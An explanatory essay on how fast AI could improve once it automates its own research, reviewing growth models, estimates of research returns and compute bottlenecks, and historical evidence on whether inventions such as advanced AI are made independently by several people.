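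Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his view as many people improving many technologies over decades. Each technology would be a starting point for others, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railroad. If so, no team would get very far ahead, because each would depend on tools and ideas from the rest.

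Progress since then has come about more as Hanson expected, but its speed fits Yudkowsky's view better. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", an idea heavily influenced by computer vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions gains from steps as ordinary as removing duplicated text from training data. But Yudkowsky has since said that AI in the 2010s grew and generalized much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson.

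Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, revived the basement scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects superintelligence to come from a different and simpler learning method, closer to the brain's, rather than from large language models. He thinks a small team that discovered this method could quickly go from weak systems to superintelligence. He still held this view in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, which the interviewer arranged after being surprised at how capable AI coding tools had become.

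One objection is that if a much more powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that when a technology has enormous profit potential, it is rare for a sudden breakthrough to come many years after it was possible. His examples of the exceptions include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has its thickest part nearer the hands. These examples show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades. They are weaker evidence that people have overlooked a much more powerful AI method, because far more money is spent on AI, hundreds of billions of dollars a year, than was spent on designing bats.

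A learning method as efficient as the human brain's would be a plausible candidate for the cheap, decisive step, if it exists and if a few people could find it without large experiments. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 operations and suppose that the first AI able to do all AI research will need about 10^28 to train. That would make the brain 10,000 times as efficient at learning, though they allow for anything from 100 to a million times. A thousand chips that each managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, would perform 10^24 operations in a month, at a price many start-ups could afford.

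Recent improvements are not encouraging for small teams. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the efficiency of the main phase of training has risen about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many of the new methods mainly help people who already have a great deal of computing power. A brain-like method might be different, but nothing in the recent record suggests that it would be.

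### How the growth model works

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research nonprofit Forethought, explains the economics with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows toward a halt. If those later doublings need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and in principle infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

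Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce, but ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the work needed grows less than twofold with each doubling.

Economists write this as an equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the research effort:

rate of change of A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ sets the overall speed. λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if it is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast because they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

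Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R and dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as A rises, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. The returns to research, r = λ/β, are therefore above 1 in a runaway and below 1 in a fizzle. In this model, growth can slow down even when AI does all the research and improves itself in every round, so machines that can design better machines don't guarantee the intelligence explosion I. J. Good expected.

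Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and r = 1.2, that is 87 percent, and with r = 0.8 it is 115 percent. (Strictly, β = 1 and r = 1.2 imply that λ is 1.2, so that researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. Most economists assume λ is at most 1. If it is exactly 1, the two figures become 89 and 119 percent.)

The model keeps the number of chips fixed because software can change fastest. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes two other feedback loops. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more of them. Physical limits would eventually stop both of these loops and the software loop.

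### What a small step can do

Suppose a researcher's tweak moves r from 0.99 to 1.01, turning a fizzle into a runaway. Each doubling then takes only 0.7 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a month and λ is 1, a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings, takes 9.7 months instead of 10.3, so hardly anyone would notice the difference for most of a year.

The table shows how long the same thousandfold improvement takes for other values of r. The last column uses λ = 0.3, Davidson and Houlden's median guess for AI researchers sharing a fixed amount of computing power.

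| r | Time if λ = 1 | Time if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24.6 months | 12.8 months |
| 1.01 | 9.7 months | 9.9 months |
| 1.2 | 6.3 months | 8.6 months |
| 3 | 2.7 months | 5.8 months |

A higher r can shorten the process, but not from months to days. As long as λ is at most 1 and ideas don't get easier to find, doubling the number of AI researchers can at most double the pace of research, so each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, ten doublings take at least about two months. For the world to change within hours, as Vinge imagined, something outside the feedback loop would have to make the first doubling happen within hours.

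If someone found a learning method 10,000 times as efficient, A would jump suddenly, whatever the value of r. With λ = 1 and r = 1.2, later progress would also be 4.6 times as fast as before. With r = 0.8, it would be a tenth as fast, assuming that the discovery used up easy ideas just as ordinary progress does, though a really new method might open up more of them. In either case, most of the suddenness would come from the discovery itself.

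Spare hardware, known as an overhang, is another way to get a fast start. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In 2025 Forethought estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. If a new method turned those copies into competent researchers, research effort would increase sharply as soon as somebody switched them on.

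Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much labor. They guess that this would make software progress about 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. The guess of 8 fits the λ of 0.3, since 900^0.3 is about 7.7.

The leap might be smaller, because the first such systems could need a lot of computing power to run. If one of them needs thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one second, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Weaker systems may also have sped up research before then and found the easier improvements, which would leave fewer for their successors.

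Spare chips are also useful only to whoever controls them. A team in a basement would have to rent or steal a data center's worth of computing power, or take its idea to a company that had a data center, any of which would give other people a chance to notice. The overhang therefore makes a sudden start more plausible at a large company than in a basement.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort has grown. In Forethought's crudest example, the efficiency of algorithms of all kinds typically rose by 28 percent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, which would make r about 4. Tadepalli, who works at the research institute GovAI, made a similar comparison for recent AI. The amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power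 can do has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithmic growth rates is 1.07.

The table includes some of the other published estimates that Tadepalli collected. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are statistical intervals and others are the researchers' own judgments.

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
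|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several kinds of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of AI work at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Forethought's range comes from years when researchers kept getting more and better chips. Eth and Davidson lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is fixed. Ho and Whitfill warn that their inputs are also poor. For one set of estimates, they used the number of published papers to measure research effort, which misses ideas from other fields.

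Nearly all the estimates of r are compatible with both a runaway and a fizzle. This uncertainty matters more for how far the process goes than for how sudden it is, because values slightly above and slightly below 1 produce almost the same first year. Davidson and Houlden think software could improve by another 6 to 16 powers of ten after AI takes over the research, and r would fall as software approached the limit. Their simulations give about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years do. Davidson and Houlden rule out a year of progress 30 times as fast as in recent years unless there is a major change of paradigm, which Byrnes expects.

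The basic model has a weakness: it treats more researchers as equivalent to better ones. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford, which is hard to believe. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

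A runaway then needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely cheap to run on the tasks it can do, but the people who do the rest limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability, well above the 1 that a runaway needs, but only 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations, though Tadepalli says this figure is not a probability. The biggest unknown is how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth on that measure produce a runaway, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth do.

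In this version, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks steadily but never reaches zero. A runaway can therefore begin without AI taking over research at any single moment, and there may be no single event that triggers it.

Cunningham and colleagues take a different measure of the feedback loop: how much more productive research becomes when AI gets a little better. They use a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They calculate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points and compounded, that is 9 percent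 per point, below the threshold.

The average may understate the recent rate, because AI gave engineers little measurable help at the beginning of that period and most of the gain may have come late. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the increase was 19 percent per point, which is enough. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, though they believe the effect is growing. A twofold gain over those eight points would bring the rate back to 9 percent per point.

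They also point out that an acceleration may not last. Suppose that training an AI system consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no computing power, the total falls only by half, and then the acceleration ends. The researchers who started it could easily mistake it for the beginning of an intelligence explosion.

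### Whether experiments would slow it down

Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. A lot of AI research is trial and error, in which a researcher trains a model to test an idea and waits for the result. A million AI researchers with no more chips than before would soon face very long waits to run their experiments.

Writers at Epoch AI turned this into an economic argument. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1 for labor and computing power, adding researchers can speed up progress only to a limit. They used a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) calculates that, at 0.7 and with the two inputs equally important at the start, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make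 software progress only about six times as fast. Other economic estimates put the maximum between about 2 and 100 times.

Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI, and he finds any maximum below ten implausible. The figures come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas a runaway would change it by several powers of ten. They also describe the effect of having more workers, while AI systems doing research would get smarter and faster too. And when AI software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips.

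A commenter on *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* raised another objection, using a hypothetical world with as many chips as ours but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than ordinary people. Bob could use the same formula to show that no number of researchers would ever make progress more than 32 times as fast as his. If the real world has 10,000 times as much research labor as Bob's, then by his calculation it is already 15 times as fast as he is and could only about double its speed. But applying the formula from the real world's current position gives a maximum of 32 times its current speed. The maximum therefore depends heavily on the unproven assumption that labor and computing power are equally important today.

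Davidson found a related historical argument compelling: the ratio of labor to computing power has changed by powers of ten without either becoming a hard limit. He thought this argument was weaker if the scarce input is experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

Whitfill and Wu's result in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) depends on that distinction. They estimated the elasticity from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek paid for staff and chips between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became far cheaper relative to staff, the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the two look like easy substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58. If they are, a runaway needs only an r above 1.

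But the largest models also grew, and researchers may need to run experiments of nearly that size. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. A runaway would then require improvements to get easier to find as software gets better, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

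Their data can't show which version is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and final training runs only 10 percent. A constant error in the ratio would not change the two elasticities, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

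Ho and Whitfill consider an elasticity of 1, where labor can always add something but counts only in proportion to its share of research spending. They estimate that computing power takes about two-thirds of that spending, which leaves about one-third for labor. With the chips fixed, r falls to a third of its value, so their estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and their other central estimates also fall below 1. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already includes a milder correction of the same kind, with a labor share of one-half. The choice between one-half and one-third can therefore move a central estimate across the threshold of 1.

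Time is a separate limit, because some experiments have to finish before anyone can design the next ones. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Training the most powerful models takes months. If every generation of AI needs a two-month training run, there can be at most six generations a year, however fast the AIs doing the research think.

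Forethought replies that better researchers would get more out of each experiment. They could catch mistakes before a run starts, choose the tests that would teach them most, and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. They could also test ideas on small models, which saves time and chips. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Training runs could also get shorter. With a 30-fold gain in efficiency, researchers could cut the next run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful system. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better software around a model, need no long training run.

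This reply is convincing for improvements to well-understood designs, but less so for a new learning method, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and finding out takes a large experiment. But Davidson notes that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because the biggest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were the main limit, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly by giving researchers computing budgets of random size and recording how much each one discovers.

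In 2025 Davidson put the chance of a software runaway despite these limits at 10 to 40 percent. By a runaway he meant a gain equivalent to at least 100,000 times as much training computation, in less than a year and without new hardware. That is about 17 doublings, or one every three weeks on average. Even this would be far too slow for a runaway over a weekend, which would require an AI to improve itself without long training runs or large experiments, or to start with a single enormous gain.

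## How often inventions are made more than once

For a runaway to happen over a weekend, someone would have to think of a way to make one enormous gain. Different people sometimes have the same idea independently, which sociologists call multiple discovery. If ideas normally arrive this way, then when one researcher declines to take a step, someone else will soon take it. Otherwise, an idea can go unused for decades, and one person's decision can make a big difference.

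### The technology tree

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, use multiple discovery to argue that the future course of technology is more or less fixed. They describe technologies as a tree that nobody designed, in which each technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope, for example, before people knew how to grind lenses. In their view, once people have everything an invention needs, somebody soon makes it, so a person who declines to work on it changes very little.

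Two kinds of evidence suggest that inventions are often made more than once. The first is simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminum. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The second is that societies with no contact have developed the same things. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than ten thousand years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, the number zero, currency and standing armies.

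For AI, they infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They conclude that AI able to replace human workers entirely is coming, and that people can choose only whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it. They concede that people can hold back a technology like human cloning, which offers no quick advantage, but think people can't hold back one like nuclear weapons.

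The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and they end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They have an obvious interest in persuading talented engineers that abstaining is pointless, though that doesn't make them wrong.

Their GPT-4 example is weaker than it looks. Computing power was the last missing ingredient only because researchers at Google had already published the transformer in 2017. Nvidia also sold so many chips partly because AI developers wanted them, so people's choices helped determine when enough computing power became available. GPT-4 is also only one example, with a short gap between when it became possible and when it was built. Nobody can list the inventions that have been possible for years but haven't been thought of yet.

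### A century of lists

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of parallel discoveries in their 1922 paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?* According to the chapter "Convergence" in Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. The website Heleo gives their total as 148. At least six men, for example, claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railroad. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railroad wasn't inevitable once people had railroads and electric motors.

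Later lists were longer. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that the sociologist Robert Merton had 264 cases of multiple discovery by 1961, and that the psychologist Dean Simonton reached 1,434 after ten years of searching by hand.

Merton went further than his list could support when he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, even those with a single known discoverer. The blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* mentions his example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries stayed unknown after his death until other people made them again. Merton also thought that many scientists drop a project when they hear that someone else has finished it, so the record shows one discoverer where there would have been several. This surely happens, but this argument makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because anyone can claim that others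 would have made a lone discovery too if they hadn't heard the news.

Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators turn their attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues' tree covers only the knowledge and tools. Attention also depends on money, fashion and social needs, all of which people can change.

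In 1978 Simonton examined how many discoveries on his lists had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The counts roughly followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare, independent chance events produce. Chance can produce this pattern even if no discovery is inevitable, though Kelly takes it as a sign that inventors are interchangeable and their inventions inevitable.

Suppose that each possible discovery has one discoverer on average, and that everyone works independently. Then 37 percent of possible discoveries have exactly one discoverer, 18 percent have two, 8 percent have three or more, and 37 percent have none. Nobody can list the discoveries in that last group. Many discoveries can therefore be made more than once even when people miss more than a third of what they could have found.

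Li and colleagues replaced searching by hand with data on more than 40 million journal articles. They used the disruption index, which measures how far a paper displaces the work it builds on:

D = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

N₁ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N₂ the number that cite both, and N₃ the number that cite only the references. They selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and an index above 0.2, and counted two of these papers as multiple discoveries if they had the same most-cited reference. For instance, James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on DNA displaced an incorrect triple-helix model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, which Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling rejected the same year.

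The resulting distribution has a long tail, with more large groups of related discoveries than a Poisson distribution would produce. Li and colleagues also found long tails when they reanalyzed Merton's and Simonton's lists. They reject Merton's mathematics but conclude that he was right about inevitability.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because papers with a common ancestor aren't independent. Their authors read the same work and often each other's. Watson and Crick, for example, had seen some of Franklin's X-ray evidence before they built their model. Li and colleagues themselves write that multiple discoveries "are not independent". If one paper inspired a dozen successors, removing it might have delayed all twelve. A large group could therefore mean that a field depended heavily on one person.

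Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) found in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that the index also gives misleading scores to some of the clearest cases of simultaneous discovery. On November 11, 1974, teams under Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle, and their papers cited each other. One of the papers scored −0.64, near the bottom, but would have scored 0.80, in the top 1 percent, without those citations.

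Kim and colleagues developed another measure and used it to find pairs of physics papers from the same year that later researchers had used in similar ways. They checked the 80 candidates with more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 were independent discoveries of the same thing, but in another 30, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers.

A long tail could mean that some discoveries are within many people's reach and others within almost nobody's. If a discovery would have three independent discoverers on average, the chance that everyone misses it is 5 percent. If it would have 0.1 on average, the chance is 90 percent. The important question is therefore which kind of discovery AI depends on.

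### Lists and rates

A list of inventions made more than once can't show how common they are, because its compilers didn't count the inventions made only once. Kelly thinks the best evidence that they are common comes from scientists' own reports. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed nearly 2,000 academics in 1966, and 63 percent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once.

The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, uses a different answer from the same survey. Only 1.2 percent of respondents said that someone had already beaten them on their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. The two answers are consistent because a small risk per project adds up over a career. A scientist who carries out 40 projects with a 2.5 percent risk each has a 64 percent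 chance of being beaten at least once.

The table compares this figure with others that Clancy collected and with a count of major inventions from Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Construction Physics, 2025).

| Evidence | What counts as a multiple | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Academics' current projects, 1966 | Someone else gets there first | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams work on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
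| New technical words in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduce the word in the same year | 5.6%, probably too high |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | A formal dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | Several successes or near-successes | 38% |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | Any other workable description or serious effort | 55% |

The protein figure is probably the most reliable. Structural biologists normally submit their results to a shared database, which usually keeps them confidential until publication. Researchers can therefore see when two teams were unknowingly working on the same protein.

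The patent figure comes from disputes under an old American rule that gave a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. When two groups applied for the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding to decide who had been first. It made 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications. Even if every dispute involved two groups independently making the same invention, that is only about 1 dispute per 5,000 successful applications.

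This rate almost certainly understates how often people have the same idea. As INSEAD Knowledge points out, the patent system has to give the rights to one team, even if many inventors had the idea. An inventor who learns of a rival's patent has little reason to apply. Clancy estimates from rejected applications that people reinvent up to 8 percent of patented inventions within a decade, though he doesn't put much weight on the number.

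Potter began with Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and kept about 190 made between 1800 and 1970. For each one, he looked for other people who had described a workable version, seriously tried to build one, or succeeded. He found such people for 105 inventions, and multiple successes or near-successes for 72. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. The rate of multiple invention changed little over time and was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

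The other 33 cases are weaker evidence that someone else would have made the invention if its inventor hadn't. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs filed its own, but he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of the time. Potter tried to exclude copying, and mentions that Thomas Hancock worked out how to vulcanize rubber only after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But when historians called two efforts independent, Potter generally accepted their judgment.

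Potter's rate of 38 percent is more than ten times Clancy's 2 to 3 percent. Part of the difference comes from the time allowed, since Clancy's figure covers one project, whereas Potter counted attempts years or even decades apart. Most of the difference is probably due to selection, because Clancy's figures describe ordinary research and Potter's describe inventions that changed the world.

### How long an idea waits

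Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would have happened if a discoverer had dropped the idea. If somebody else has a chance p of finding it each year, the chance that nobody else has found it after t years is (1 − p)^t.

| Chance per year | Unfound after 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 22% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 17% | 0.1% | almost none |

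At 2 to 3 percent a year, most ideas would still be undiscovered after twenty years. If a typical project takes two years instead of one, the 2 to 3 percent covers two years, and 74 to 82 percent of ideas would still be undiscovered after twenty. At 10 percent a year, only 12 percent of ideas would be undiscovered by then.

If an idea has a chance p of being found each year, the average wait is 1/p years, which is 40 years at 2.5 percent and 10 years at 10 percent. Abstaining can therefore delay an invention by years even when somebody else is bound to make it eventually. Even at 2.5 percent per year, more than 99 percent of ideas would be found within two centuries, so low rates are evidence only against advanced AI coming soon.

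The formula assumes p stays the same, but Clancy doubts it does. A missed idea may become easier to see as people learn more about the surrounding area. But researchers may also move on to other problems and never come back.

He has better evidence that p varies between ideas. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Valuable patents are also more likely than others to block a later application for something too similar.

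Clancy concludes that when an idea looks important in advance, many people are trying to find it, so someone else would probably find it if one person failed. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only after they are found are more likely to be missed. If the one person working on such an idea gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else finds it.

Potter is less worried about this. His list includes inventions whose importance was recognized only later, such as electrical induction, and the rate of multiples was still high. He calls this weak evidence because he didn't calculate separate rates for the two groups. The list also includes only ideas that somebody found, so it can't show how many good ideas everyone missed.

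### When science split in two

Politics divided science twice in the twentieth century, which allows a rough test of the technology tree. If the tree largely determines what people discover next, scientists on both sides should have kept making the same discoveries.

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent. Clancy describes a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger that compared the titles of scientific papers. Before 1914, a paper's closest matches from a future enemy country were about as similar to it as those from its own country. During the war, the two sides' titles grew less alike every year. This is decent evidence that scientists' research diverges when they can't read each other's work. But titles reveal topics rather than particular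 discoveries, and governments at war may also have wanted different things from their scientists.

The Cold War lasted much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that Soviet mathematicians had developed whole areas that Americans had hardly touched, partly because Andrei Kolmogorov had spent decades training students in Moscow. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

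But the arrival of Soviet ideas doesn't seem to have transformed the quality of American mathematics. Clancy suggests that the most important results may have crossed the border anyway, or that mathematicians on both sides had found them.

Kelly describes seven teams that did nuclear research in secret during the Second World War, some on opposing sides and some in different parts of the same country. Six found the four-factor formula, which physicists use to work out whether a chain reaction can sustain itself, and the seventh, in Japan, came close. If any one of the six had missed it, the other five would still have had it.

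These teams had all started from the same published discovery, the splitting of uranium, and knew it might lead to a weapon. That fits Clancy's rule. Most pure mathematics offered no such reward, so fewer people were likely to be looking for the same result.

Even so, only two of the six teams used the formula in experiments, and only one of those built a bomb. The other four treated it as mere theory.

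### Whether AI has backups

By Clancy's rule, AI research should have plenty of backups today, because companies spend enormous sums on it for widely understood reasons. Recent releases also look like multiple discovery. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. By the end of that year, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models of the same kind.

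But Hall and Héroult had never heard of each other, whereas AI laboratories read the same papers, hire each other's staff and mostly buy the same company's chips. Google's and DeepSeek's researchers also knew that OpenAI had succeeded before they released their own versions. Knowing that is valuable in itself, because it shows which research is worth funding. In this respect they were more like Hancock, who had a sample of Goodyear's rubber, than the discoverers of stainless steel.

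This sharing would make one laboratory's decision to stop work matter even less, because the others would already have most of what it knew. But the number of laboratories is poor evidence that AI would have reached this point without particular people, because ten laboratories that all depend on one paper count as only one discovery.

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Luke Drago argues that a few unusual choices brought general intelligence decades closer. Google published the transformer although it could have made more money by keeping it secret. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return. When it released ChatGPT, most of its staff didn't expect it to succeed.

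"Decades" is probably an overestimate for the transformer. Other researchers had published the attention mechanism at its core in 2014, and many groups were trying to improve machine translation, the task its inventors first tested it on. Somebody would probably have found a similar design within a few years. Drago's argument is stronger for the early 2000s, when only a handful of people kept working on neural networks and few researchers thought they were worth pursuing. Clancy would expect the fewest backups for an idea like this, whose importance most researchers saw only later.

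The present is different again, because many companies are looking for the next step in AI. Drago replies that very few people can push the frontier forward, and reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and was turned down. If talent is that scarce, researchers can delay a development by refusing to work on it. But a company makes an offer like that only when it has rivals, and those rivals would presumably continue the work.

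### Replies to the technology tree

Drago also disputes the history. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilizations made independently, and they use the Aztecs as their main example. But the Aztecs put wheels on toys and never used them for transport. Some historians say this was because they lacked suitable draft animals. Drago answers that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

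The wheel is a good counterexample to the idea that people use a technology soon after it becomes possible. It is less useful as a guide to AI, because the Aztecs had no neighbors with carts. Until the Spanish arrived, the competition that Dafoe describes could not pressure them to adopt wheels. Today, by contrast, every country can see what its rivals are building.

Drago's more general complaint is that nobody could prove the theory wrong. The theory's supporters can say that any technology that arrived offered a decisive advantage and that any that didn't arrive lacked one. Judging the advantage beforehand would solve this problem, and AI would pass that test because investors and governments already expect it to be enormously valuable. The objection therefore weakens the theory as a general law of history more than its application to AI.

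He also thinks people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Governments subsidized solar and wind power long before either could compete with coal, and costs fell as companies built more. Barnett and colleagues could reply that cheap solar power would have come eventually. But if a technology does harm, replacing it thirty years earlier matters a great deal.

Drago finds it suspicious that people who believe in an inevitable future work so hard to recruit for it. That is a little unfair, because someone can think a technology is certain and still want to have it sooner or to profit from it. Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to speed it up. But if hiring engineers can speed it up, those engineers can also slow it down by staying away. (Drago has a commercial interest of his own, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works on behalf of individual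 users.)

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that runs downhill whatever barriers people put up. This assumes that people will never get much better at acting together. The Tokugawa shoguns had no satellites, no inspectors and no treaties with the countries that were building steamships. Better ways to monitor one another might let a group of states refuse a technology that none could resist alone, and AI might help with the monitoring.

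Individuals can also matter enormously without changing which inventions people make. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and an officer named Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had passed on the report as genuine, a nuclear war might have followed, and nobody would have been building large language models forty years later. Even if a technology tree fixes which technologies come next, people might not survive to develop them. Petrov's decision isn't evidence, though, that an invention depends on one particular inventor.

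The evidence counts most against the idea that technologies arrive "in roughly the same way" whatever people choose. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had far less effect there than in Europe because they had thousands of characters to cast. Kelly counts 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison and notes that the bulbs varied widely in shape, material and voltage. He believes that the light bulb, like other inventions, was inevitable as a general idea but not in its particular form. Li and colleagues likewise think that science could have adopted Alonzo Church's version of computability instead of Turing's and still advanced.

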